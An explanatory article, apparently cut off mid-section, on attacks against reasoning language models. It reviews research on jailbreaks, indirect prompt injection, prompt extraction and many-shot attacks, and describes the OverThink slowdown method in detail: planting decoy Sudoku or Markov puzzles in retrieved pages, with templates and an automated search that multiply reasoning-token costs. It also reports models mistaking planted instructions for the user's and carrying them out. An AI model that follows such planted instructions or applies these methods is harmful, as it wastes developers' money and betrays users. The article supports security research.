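# Adversarial attacks that exploit long reasoning in language models

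## How reasoning models work and what an attacker can gain

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI popularized the approach with o1, introduced in September 2024, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all work this way. The reasoning improves answers to hard questions in mathematics, programming and science, but attackers can exploit it. An attacker can plant a laborious puzzle in a web page that a model will read, so that the model runs up a large bill on someone else's account. An attacker can also surround a harmful request with long stretches of harmless reasoning, which makes some models less likely to refuse. However, researchers have also found that models resist many attacks better when they have more room to reason. Comparing these results requires knowing how models produce their reasoning,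 who pays for it, and how researchers count a successful attack.

### Tokens and the reasoning trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a short unit of text, often a word or a piece of one. The model picks each token by calculating what is likely to follow the text so far, which includes the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the model's own output.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, divide a reasoning model's process into two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model writes intermediate tokens, called reasoning tokens, each of which depends on the input and the tokens before it. Together, these tokens form the reasoning trace. In the response stage, the model writes its answer, which depends on the input and the whole trace, including any text that isn't useful. A short-answer model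 skips the first stage, either because it was never trained for it or because someone has switched its reasoning off or cut it to a minimum.

Reasoning at length before answering can make a model much more accurate. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, with one attempt at each problem, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high school students. The short-answer model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI gave it more time to reason.

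Harder problems tend to produce longer traces. OpenAI's current guide for developers gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the complexity of the problem. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the same pattern. A simple factual question may produce no reasoning, while a tricky debugging task produces a lot. Hard problems take more steps and lead to more false starts for the model to correct.

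Reasoning length depends on how hard a problem is for the model, which people guess badly. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, measured how many reasoning tokens three early reasoning models spent on different kinds of problem. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 tokens on average, while a simple Sudoku took 21,080. Sudoku calls for little insight, but it involves many small steps, any of which may go wrong. Tedium therefore matters more than depth when an attacker chooses a decoy problem, a harmless puzzle planted to draw out long reasoning.

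### Who pays for the trace, and who can read it

Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as other output tokens, and reasoning can make up most of the bill. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. At that price, a reasoning trace of 500 tokens costs 2 cents and one of 20,000 tokens costs 80 cents.

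The person asking the question often pays nothing extra for a long trace. Many chatbots and coding assistants are applications that one company has built on another company's model. The developer pays the model provider by the token but offers users a free tier or a flat subscription, so the developer pays for the extra tokens, as Kumar and colleagues point out. Long traces also take time, so the user waits longer and other people's requests may have to queue.

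Users usually cannot see the reasoning they pay for. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed only a summary of the trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. To monitor the model, OpenAI wanted to read its unaltered reasoning for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. That meant not training the trace to follow content policies, and OpenAI did not want to show the public a trace without that training.

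The competitive worry has since proved well founded. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, some of them aimed at its reasoning, to train their own models. Customers now see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, though they pay for the full trace, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Google's models. By contrast, anyone can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, run them and read the full trace. Even closed models have sometimes revealed hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes restrictions introduced in 2026 because some users could get Claude to reveal reasoning that was supposed to stay encrypted.

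Hiding the trace stops outsiders from studying the reasoning and refining an attack against it, but it also stops users from noticing that the model has reasoned at length about a puzzle unrelated to their request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an application's developer can monitor that number and notice a spike, but can't tell from it what caused the spike.

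### Controlling the length

A reasoning budget is a limit or target for the number of reasoning tokens. Developers who build on commercial models mostly set one indirectly, through an effort setting sent with each request. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. These settings influence how many reasoning tokens the model uses but don't fix the number. Anthropic calls its setting soft guidance, and at any level the model still uses more tokens on input that looks harder.

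There is also a firm token limit, but it covers the reasoning and the answer together. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning stops there, so the customer pays for the reasoning and may receive no answer. For this reason, OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Turning reasoning off has become harder. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to none, and Anthropic does not let customers disable reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare these models with and without reasoning, which would be the cleanest experiment. They have to use the lowest effort setting instead.

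Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves have a more direct method. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which alters the trace as the model writes it. To shorten the trace, the software running the model inserts the end-of-reasoning marker once the trace reaches a set length, and the model then gives its best current answer. To prolong the trace, the software blocks that marker when the model is about to produce it and adds a word such as "Wait". In the paper's example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

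Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem exam. The gains flattened by the sixth forced continuation, and too many continuations could send the model into repetitive loops. A later analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that most or all of the relationship between length and accuracy came from cutting traces short. Adding "Wait" had erratic effects. The model improved at the fourth addition and got worse at the fifth.

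Wu and colleagues' security experiments used budget forcing to vary the reasoning of open-weight models between 100 and 16,000 tokens. A model cut off after 100 tokens may behave quite differently from one that needed only 100 tokens. The same caution applies to long reasoning, where the model wrote some of the text only because the software kept it from stopping.

### What attackers want and how they get in

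The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can control. It treats wasting resources as an attack on availability, meaning other people's timely access to the system, and lists increased computation as one way to harm availability. A slowdown attack is an input designed to make a model use far more reasoning tokens than its task needs. The attacker extracts nothing from the model, so the attack is worthwhile only to someone who profits from the victim's costs or delays, or enjoys causing them.

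Another goal is to obtain forbidden content. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One proposal, known as refusal dilution, is that long harmless reasoning can help jailbreaks succeed by weakening the internal signal behind a refusal. Attackers also try to redirect models to follow their instructions instead of the user's. Redirection should be considered separately from the other two goals because some of the best evidence that longer reasoning protects models comes from tests of redirection, not jailbreaks.

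The simplest way to attack a model is to send it a malicious prompt, which anyone with an account can do. An attacker can also alter something the model will read while serving someone else, such as a web page, code repository or email. Hiding instructions in such material is called indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both instructions and data as text through a single channel and can mistake one for the other. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone has typed into an ordinary form.

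Jailbreaks mostly come through the prompt, since the person who wants the forbidden text is the one typing. Slowdown attacks make more sense through retrieved text, because an attacker who submits a puzzle directly may have to pay for the reasoning. A free service is an exception, since its users can waste its computing power without paying. In the attack that Kumar and colleagues designed, the planted text must also leave the model's answer intact, because a user who gets a correct reply has no reason to complain and the waste can continue.

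### Counting tokens and counting successes

The standard measure of a slowdown attack is amplification, the number of reasoning tokens under attack divided by the number without it. Kumar and colleagues write R(q, z) for the reasoning tokens that a model spends on a question q when it also reads some outside text z. If z* is the version of the text that the attacker has altered, then

amplification = R(q, z*) / R(q, z).

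Suppose a model uses 700 reasoning tokens to answer a question about a clean web page and 9,100 to answer the same question after someone has tampered with the page. The amplification is 9,100/700, or 13. Token counts vary between runs, so researchers need to average over multiple runs.

The ratio also depends heavily on how many tokens the original question needed. A puzzle that adds 9,000 tokens gives an amplification of 46 if the question needed 200 tokens, but only 2.8 if it needed 5,000, although the victim loses the same amount of money in both cases. A large ratio may mean only that the original question was easy, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the added cost.

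Researchers usually measure jailbreaks and injections by their attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which the attacker gets the intended result. If a researcher sends 200 harmful requests, once each, and the model complies with 30, the rate is 15%. Readers can conclude little from that figure unless they know how the researcher obtained it.

A person, or more often another model, decides whether a response counts as compliance. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as compliance or refusal. Under a rule like that, a response that agrees to help but gives only vague, useless advice can count as a success for the attacker. A judge scoring whether the response would help anyone do harm would probably count it as a failure. The score can also depend on whether the judge reads only the final answer or the reasoning trace as well.

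The set of requests can matter even more. In OpenAI's tests at the launch of o1, GPT-4o gave safe responses to 99% of standard harmful prompts and o1-preview, an early version of o1, to 99.5%. Anyone who stopped there would have called the two models equal. On a harder set of jailbreaks and borderline cases the figures were 71% and 93%. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test with its own scoring rule, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84. (None of this isolates the effect of reasoning, since the two models also differed in their training.)

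An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each attempt at a request succeeds 15% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Two studies could therefore report rates of 15% and 80% for the same model because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. Real attempts are seldom independent, however. If the model always complied with the same 15% of requests and never with the rest, ten tries would gain the attacker nothing.

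### What "attack surface" means

Both sides of the argument about reasoning use the phrase "attack surface". Wu and colleagues write that longer reasoning chains inherently enlarge it, and Kumar and colleagues describe a surface for exhausting resources. NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Read strictly, this definition covers only where an attacker can try something, but researchers who write about reasoning models often also mean how often attempts succeed and how much damage they do.

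So "does reasoning enlarge the attack surface?" contains three questions:

1. Does reasoning make new kinds of attack possible?
2. Do old kinds of attack succeed more often against a model that reasons, or that reasons for longer?
3. Does each successful attack cost the victim more?

The answers to these questions can differ. A reasoning model might refuse more jailbreaks than the short-answer model it replaced but still let strangers inflate the bill for running it, so the answer would be no to the second question and yes to the third. The expected loss from a given kind of attack can be estimated as the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the harm done by each success. The second and third questions are about factors in that product, while a yes to the first means adding the expected loss from another kind of attack to the total. Evidence on one question does not settle the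 others. For example, a falling success rate for jailbreaks does not show how much a planted Sudoku adds to the bill.

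## The view that longer reasoning makes models harder to attack

The main evidence that reasoning protects models came from OpenAI's January 2025 paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in several ways while varying how much the models reasoned. Most of the attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

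Researchers had spent a decade trying to make neural networks resist deliberate attack, with little success. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to respond correctly anyway. This is expensive, often makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, and protects best against attacks the developers anticipated, so attackers look for new ones. Building larger models had also helped little.

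Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied and told the models nothing about the attacks. In the text experiments they only asked for more reasoning, which also makes these models better at mathematics. If that works in general, every improvement in reasoning also makes a model somewhat more secure without separate work on security, and developers can increase that security by asking for more reasoning when the stakes are high.

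### Attacks on tasks with clear rules

Safety policies are often vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has broken one. Zaremba and colleagues therefore concentrated on tasks with an obvious right answer. In the simplest task, the model received a math problem, a block of text that the attacker controlled, and an instruction to ignore that block. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with the correct answer times seven.

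The researchers varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning the model did. When the attacker's resources were fixed, the probability that an attack succeeded tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. Giving the attacker more resources generally raised that probability, which could offset some of the protection from longer reasoning.

One attack, many-shot jailbreaking, exploits the tendency of language models to continue a pattern. The attacker fills the block with a long series of problems, all answered in the way the attacker wants. The attacker's resources are measured by the number of tokens in the block, and at every length tested the success rate fell towards zero with enough reasoning. In one published trace of a model resisting the attack, the model sees 22 examples answered with 42 and considers giving 42 as well, but then returns to the instruction to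 ignore the block and multiplies 66 by 53 to get 3,498.

A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker tried to make models output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed against models that reasoned very little, succeeded more often as they reasoned somewhat more, and failed again once they reasoned at length. Zaremba and colleagues think that models reasoning very little lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's instructions.

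A second attack used another language model as the attacker. It wrote an attack, received a description of the target's response, and tried again, up to 25 times. Success again fell with more reasoning, but the way the plots count reasoning could produce part of this trend even if reasoning had no protective effect. The plots count the target's reasoning over a whole run of attempts, and a run ends at the first success, so quick successes tend to appear as runs with little reasoning.

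The most powerful attack bypassed text. A language model processes each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI's researchers had full access to the models, which ordinary customers don't, so they could insert lists of numbers that match no real token, known as soft tokens, and adjust them step by step to make the attacker's answer more likely. With no restrictions, the numbers grew to more than 1,000 times their normal size, and a few soft tokens were enough to succeed almost every time. Longer reasoning still helped the models resist the attack in nearly all the tasks, including when the researchers kept the soft tokens to a normal size. But a large enough number of them remained effective at every reasoning level tested. The models were most vulnerable when the real problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

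In the test closest to everyday use, researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page containing the answer, but inserted instructions in the page to output one fixed word instead. More insertions made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning its success rate fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero when the model read a series of search results and only the last was compromised. However, these injections were fairly crude, because an instruction to print an irrelevant word openly conflicts with the user's question, and a competent attacker would try to hide that conflict.

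### Human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also recruited 40 people to attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels. The testers tried to get the model to violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which level they faced, and the researchers randomized the order.

The testers attacked each level until they had 20 successful prompts for it, and the researchers recorded how many attempts each success took. The researchers then tried each successful prompt on the other four levels, so every level faced 80 prompts developed against the others.

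| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A successful attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand, but about one attempt in 23 still worked at the highest level, and the testers found their 20 successful prompts at every level. The improvement was uneven, since levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard to attack.

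Successful transfers fell from about 29 out of 80 to 15 as reasoning increased, mostly between levels 1 and 3. Part of that drop may come from the experiment's design, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had already worked against models with more reasoning, while the highest was tested only on prompts that had worked against models with less. If prompts that work against the highest level tend to be stronger, the lowest level had the harder test.

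### Why more reasoning might help

The proposed explanation is that the model often already has the rule it needs but fails to apply it. A model that answers immediately may continue the pattern in its prompt, while one that reasons first can work out who supplied each piece of text, restate the instruction it should follow, and check its intended answer against it. The trace with the 22 false examples fits this explanation.

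Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, telling instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. A specification exists that lays down what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either because it is in the prompt or because of training.
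4. The model can apply the specification to the case in front of it, even when an attacker has made that case unlike anything in its training.

The experiments concern only the fourth condition. The researchers compare the specification to law and the model to a judge. Their results suggest that a model makes fewer mistakes in applying its specification when it has more time to reason, but extra time does not add a missing rule or close a loophole in a bad one.

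They use this distinction to explain their weakest results, which came from requests for harmful information. They used two versions of the test. The first paired 60 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreak techniques and scored the model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. Robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning, so the benefit extends to many ordinary jailbreaks.

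In the second version, the attacker could reword the request freely, and extra reasoning helped little or not at all. The automated attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, so the target answered an innocent-looking question. The grader then compared that answer with the original, malicious request and counted the attack as a success if the answer was relevant to it, even though the target may have followed its policy correctly.

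Putting requests into the past tense had a similar effect. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests, but up to 25% of the time on the past-tense versions. In one example, the model refused to explain how to plagiarize academic work without getting caught, but described how people had done so in previous years, listing copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation. The grader counted this as assistance with wrongdoing, while the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. A model cannot be expected to resolve such disagreements about whether an answer breaks the rules by reasoning for longer.

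This explanation is convincing for an answer as bland as that one, but less reassuring for information with both good and bad uses. An attacker who gets such information by asking politely still has it, whether the model's reasoning or the policy was at fault. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that reasoning helps a model enforce a clearly defined rule.

### The same effect in open models

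OpenAI's experiments did not establish whether the benefit was specific to o1. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families. They used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning trace, and for these results they judged only the final answer.

Their prompt injection test gave each model a main instruction and a passage of data containing an unrelated instruction. A model passed if it ignored the unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, passed about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Most of the other models also improved.

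Wu and colleagues then tested prompt extraction, which the OpenAI study had not covered. The model's instructions contained a secret key, and the attacker's message tried to make the model reveal it. With the same increase in budget, the share of attacks that QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 60% to 80%.

The prompts in these tests told the model what to protect. In the prompt injection tests, they also explicitly told it not to follow any other instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to these directives, since a longer trace gives the model more chance to recognize them and act on them. This matches OpenAI's explanation, as does the lack of improvement on harmful requests, where the rule is less clear.

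The replication shows that the effect does not require OpenAI's training methods or a very large model. Its size is harder to interpret, since some of the gain may come from letting the model finish its reasoning instead of cutting it off. The attacks were also simple, and nobody had refined them against these models. The improvement holds only for the final answers, because the reasoning traces contained more unsafe material as they grew longer.

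### Do robust models gain the most?

Images were an exception to OpenAI's results. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet a model misidentifies the object in it. A set of 200 images altered this way to fool Google's Bard chatbot fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time. At the highest reasoning level shown, the rate was still 39%.

In October 2025, McDonald, Lei and colleagues offered the explanation, in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, that reasoning can't help much if the model has already misread the image. Their example was an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with no defensive training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only that description and asked what the picture showed, it chose "seashore", with or without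 extended reasoning. A model with thorough adversarial training described the same photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis generalizes the point. It holds that extra computation at answer time protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input are closer to the model's training data. The model can often understand a new combination of familiar parts, even if it has never seen the same attack. But if the attack has made the parts themselves unrecognizable, the model cannot apply its instructions to them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models that are already robust will gain the most from extra computation, widening the gap between them and fragile models.

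McDonald and colleagues tested the prediction on three related vision models with low, medium and high robustness. In one experiment, an attacker repeatedly adjusted an image to make the model misreport an object's shape, color or texture. The prompt could include a true statement about the object and an instruction to trust that statement over the image. The researchers increased the computation by repeating the statement and counted how many rounds of adjustment the attacker needed.

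With no statement, the attacker needed an average of 25.4 rounds against the most robust model. The average rose to 50.8 with one statement and 63.2 with five. For the least robust model, it rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. The medium model gained little under this attack, which allowed large changes to the pixels. But when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, the medium model's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 rounds. Keeping the attacked image closer to familiar data thus made the extra computation more useful, as the hypothesis implies.

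This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may seem, because repeating a sentence in the prompt uses more computation without making the model write more reasoning. Most of the gain also came from including the statement once. The four repetitions added about 12 rounds, not much more than the standard errors of the two averages, which were 8 to 10 rounds each.

In a second experiment, again on the Bard images, the models were asked to think before choosing a label. On the altered images, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the least robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the medium one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust. The more robust models gained more, as predicted, but the largest and smallest gains differ by only nine of the 200 images. Results from two much larger models without adversarial training support the prediction better. With thinking, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained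 5 percentage points on clean images and 0.5 on altered ones, while Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 10.5 on clean images and 5 on altered ones.

The most relevant test used an actual reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, with budget forcing. Thousands of tokens of reasoning did little to protect the original model. After the researchers adversarially trained the component that processes images, the same increase in reasoning helped substantially. One example was a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times and identified the insect. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one, and got the answer wrong.

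However, models that started out more robust did not always gain more from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues trained several versions of this model, some with so much emphasis on resisting attacks that they became less accurate on clean images. These versions were more robust with little or no reasoning, but gained less from it than the others. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Reasoning may help most when a model can perceive the attacked input correctly but still has mistakes to fix.

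All of these experiments use images, and most use small models, so they don't establish that the hypothesis holds for text. The general idea is still easy to apply to text. A model that has learned to recognize planted instructions can use that knowledge when it reasons, but if it mistakes them for the user's words, it may reason carefully towards the attacker's goal.

### Results from newer models

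Work published in 2026 confirms that more reasoning can protect a model but shows that it often doesn't. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest confirmation. It tested one jailbreak on several models at different effort settings. Against gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the jailbreak almost always worked with no reasoning and almost never at high effort.

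Other models in the study behaved differently. GPT-5 became much more resistant with a little reasoning, but lost part of that gain with more. Qwen 3.6 35B became more vulnerable when the researchers turned its reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed vulnerable at every reasoning setting, but it wrote only short traces, so its result is little evidence about the effect of long reasoning.

Hoang and colleagues attribute the success of gpt-oss to deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model learns to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answers. When given enough room to reason, gpt-oss wrote out relevant policies that were not in the prompt. This fits the third of OpenAI's conditions, that the model must know the rules. It also casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning alone provides the protection. Zaremba and colleagues did not train o1 against the particular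 attacks they used, but o1 relied on what it had learned about OpenAI's policies during safety training.

A stronger attacker can remove much of the benefit of longer reasoning against prompt injection. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small language model to write injections against a series of increasingly resistant targets. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, from low to high reduced this attacker's overall success by only about a tenth.

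How the injections changed during training suggests a reason. An early version of the attacker, trained on a weak model, told its target to abandon the user's task. Later versions kept the task and presented the attacker's goal as a necessary first step. Unlike the web pages in OpenAI's experiment, the later injections contain no open conflict that the target could discover by reasoning. The target has to work out that the extra step did not come from the user, which requires separating instructions from data. OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that their work did not address that ability.

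In some tests, reasoning has made injection easier. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning in Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from Alibaba, raised the attacker's success rate in nearly every setting. The paper suggests that the model became better at carrying out the injected task but not at spotting it. The o1 models may have shown a mild form of this when a little extra reasoning made them better at the attacker's task of multiplying by seven.

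Anthropic saw a similar result in one of its evaluations. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the company's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking raised the success rate of prompt injections from 14.8% to 21.7% on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic did not find this effect in its other injection tests, so the effect may depend on the attacks in that benchmark.

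Differences between models now look larger than the effect of raising reasoning effort on any one of them. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 30.4% against GPT-5.6-Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6-Luna. The test did not vary reasoning length and used different attacks from those of Yin and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. But the fifteenfold gap between Opus 5 and Terra is far larger than Terra's gain from high effort in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

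## The view that reasoning gives attackers a cost to inflate

The attackers in OpenAI's experiments wanted a wrong or forbidden answer, and extra reasoning gave the model more chances to avoid giving one. It offers little protection when the attacker's goal is to make the model reason longer. Kumar and colleagues first described such an attack, called OverThink, in February 2025, weeks after OpenAI's paper. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a page that a model will read while answering someone's question. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question as usual, so the application's developer gets a larger bill with no visible cause. In the most extreme result, o1 used 46 times its normal number of reasoning tokens and still answered all 100 questions correctly.

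Ordinary software has a similar weakness. Many programs handle typical input quickly but take far longer on a few unusual inputs, which an attacker can find and send to tie up the machine. Security researchers call this an algorithmic complexity attack, and Kumar and colleagues name it as their inspiration. A reasoning model is vulnerable in the same way because the length of its trace depends on its input. Zaremba and colleagues had already seen reasoning models spend far too long on some problems, which they called "nerd sniping".

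### The attacker's goal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize what people are saying about Nvidia's stock. The application finds some web pages and passes them to a reasoning model with the question. An attacker controls some of that text, perhaps by running a website or editing a wiki. If the application is an assistant that reads email, the attacker could send it a message instead. The victim is the company behind the application, because it pays for the tokens. A request for a story about unicorns is safe from this attack because the model needs no outside text to answer it.

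Kumar and colleagues assume only that the attacker can change something the application retrieves and can send test questions to the target model, or to a similar model if the target is out of reach. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or its reasoning trace. The paper considers both attackers who know roughly what the user will ask and attackers who don't.

The goal can be written with the notation used earlier for amplification, where R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens for question q with outside text z. Let y be the answer the model gives with the clean text, and y′ its answer with an altered text z′. The attacker looks for

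z* = the z′ that maximizes E[ R(q, z′) | y′ ≈ y ].

E is an average over many runs, but it includes only runs that meet the condition y′ ≈ y. This condition means that the answer stays the same in substance and contains no trace of the planted material. On its own, the formula would therefore give a high score to a text that ruined most answers but caused very long reasoning in the few runs where the answer stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by considering only altered texts that leave the answer intact.

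This condition distinguishes OverThink from earlier attacks that made language models produce very long answers. A user can see an overlong answer and report it. Developers also tend to discover faults when users complain about wrong answers or quality checks find them, and this attack would trigger neither. Content filters have little to catch, since a logic puzzle is harmless. The remaining signs are the token count and the delay. In a demonstration on ChatGPT, the researchers uploaded a document about Mars landings and asked who had landed there first. The model took 11 seconds with the clean document and 93 seconds with the altered one. Both times, it correctly answered that nobody had.

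### Choosing a puzzle

To find good decoys, Kumar and colleagues gave three models ten problems of each of six kinds and counted the reasoning tokens.

| Type of problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision processes | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (patterns in colored grids) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
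| 2024 Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum problems | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A Markov decision process describes how a decision-maker moves between states and collects rewards. In decoys based on it, the model must calculate the expected reward from each state, which takes routine but lengthy arithmetic. These problems and Sudoku puzzles became the study's main decoys.

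Kumar and colleagues chose decoy problems that consist of many small steps the model can check and that cause several rounds of backtracking. When a digit in a Sudoku grid breaks a rule, for example, the model has to go back, change an earlier digit and check everything that followed from it. An olympiad problem may instead depend on a single idea, and a model that finds the idea, or mistakes another for it, can write up a solution and stop.

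A decoy has to look feasible, so making it harder can backfire. When the researchers set one especially laborious calculation, the model wrote in its trace that the full working would be extremely long, assumed the results would agree, and moved on.

Whether a slowdown attack works also depends on the content of the added text. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studied robots controlled by models that read text in their surroundings. Arbitrary text did not reliably slow the models down. They reasoned for longer only when the text made the task seem to need more reasoning.

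### Giving the model a reason to solve it

Reasoning models are fairly good at detecting that a puzzle in the middle of an encyclopedia article is unrelated to the user's question, so the attacker has to include a reason to solve it. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The context-aware version ties the puzzle to the subject of the page, so that solving it appears necessary to answer the question. The attacker has to know roughly what the user will ask and write a new text for each case. The researchers tried and failed to automate the writing with GPT-4o and o1.

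The context-agnostic version consists of a puzzle and explicit instructions to solve it but keep it out of the answer. An attacker can add this text to any page without knowing the question. The text is easy to reuse, and all the large tests used it, but anyone who reads the page can see that it is out of place.

Both versions rely on a hypothesis about training. Developers train reasoning models to solve problems and follow instructions, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the models do this even with problems they merely come across, unless a safety rule forbids it. The published traces support this. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the first animal to land on the Moon, using 2,228 tokens with the clean page and 8,717 with the altered one. In the longer trace, R1 repeatedly attributes the planted instructions to the user, although they came from the retrieved page,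 and tries to carry them out.

Here the model fails the first condition that Zaremba and colleagues set for a safe response, which is being able to separate the parts of its input. Further reasoning could in principle correct the mistake, but OverThink gives the model little reason to look for it. A decoy only adds a task, so the model can complete it and still answer the user's question, whereas the planted instructions in OpenAI's web page test compete with that question.

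Recognizing a prompt as suspicious didn't always protect the models either. The researchers compared three wordings on the same murder mystery. With one, the model concluded that someone might be trying to get it to do something unusual, skipped the mathematics and answered from the story. With another, it called the prompt strange but did the whole calculation anyway. The difference seems to depend on whether the excuse for the puzzle was plausible enough, and an attacker can keep adjusting that excuse.

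### Searching for better versions

Kumar and colleagues automated some of that adjustment. Their search starts from a handwritten injection, and another language model writes a set of variants. The researchers insert each variant into the page, ask the target model a stand-in question, and score the result:

score = log₁₀(reasoning tokens with the variant / reasoning tokens with the clean page).

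A variant that multiplies the reasoning by ten scores 1, and one that multiplies it by a hundred scores 2. The logarithm keeps small random differences in token counts from influencing the search. The procedure discards variants that shorten the reasoning or make the answer reveal the puzzle. The highest-scoring remaining variants become examples for the language model to imitate in the next round, and the process repeats until it reaches a target score or a set number of rounds.

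The researchers first tested this on o1 with only five questions. Without an attack, o1 used 751 reasoning tokens on average.

| Attack on o1 (five questions) | Reasoning tokens | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware, handwritten | 1,711 | 2.3 |
| Context-agnostic, handwritten | 7,313 | 9.7 |
| Context-aware, after search | 5,850 | 7.8 |
| Context-agnostic, after search | 13,555 | 18.1 |

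The search nearly doubled the effect of the better handwritten attack, but it needed that attack as a starting point. Without the context-agnostic template, the amplification was only 1.47.

It is less clear which version is stronger in general. The paper says the context-agnostic attack is, and the o1 results support this, but the table comparing the variants in its latest revision shows the reverse. The ranking may well depend on the model, since the tests use so few questions and each revision has new models.

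### Why the largest figure is 46

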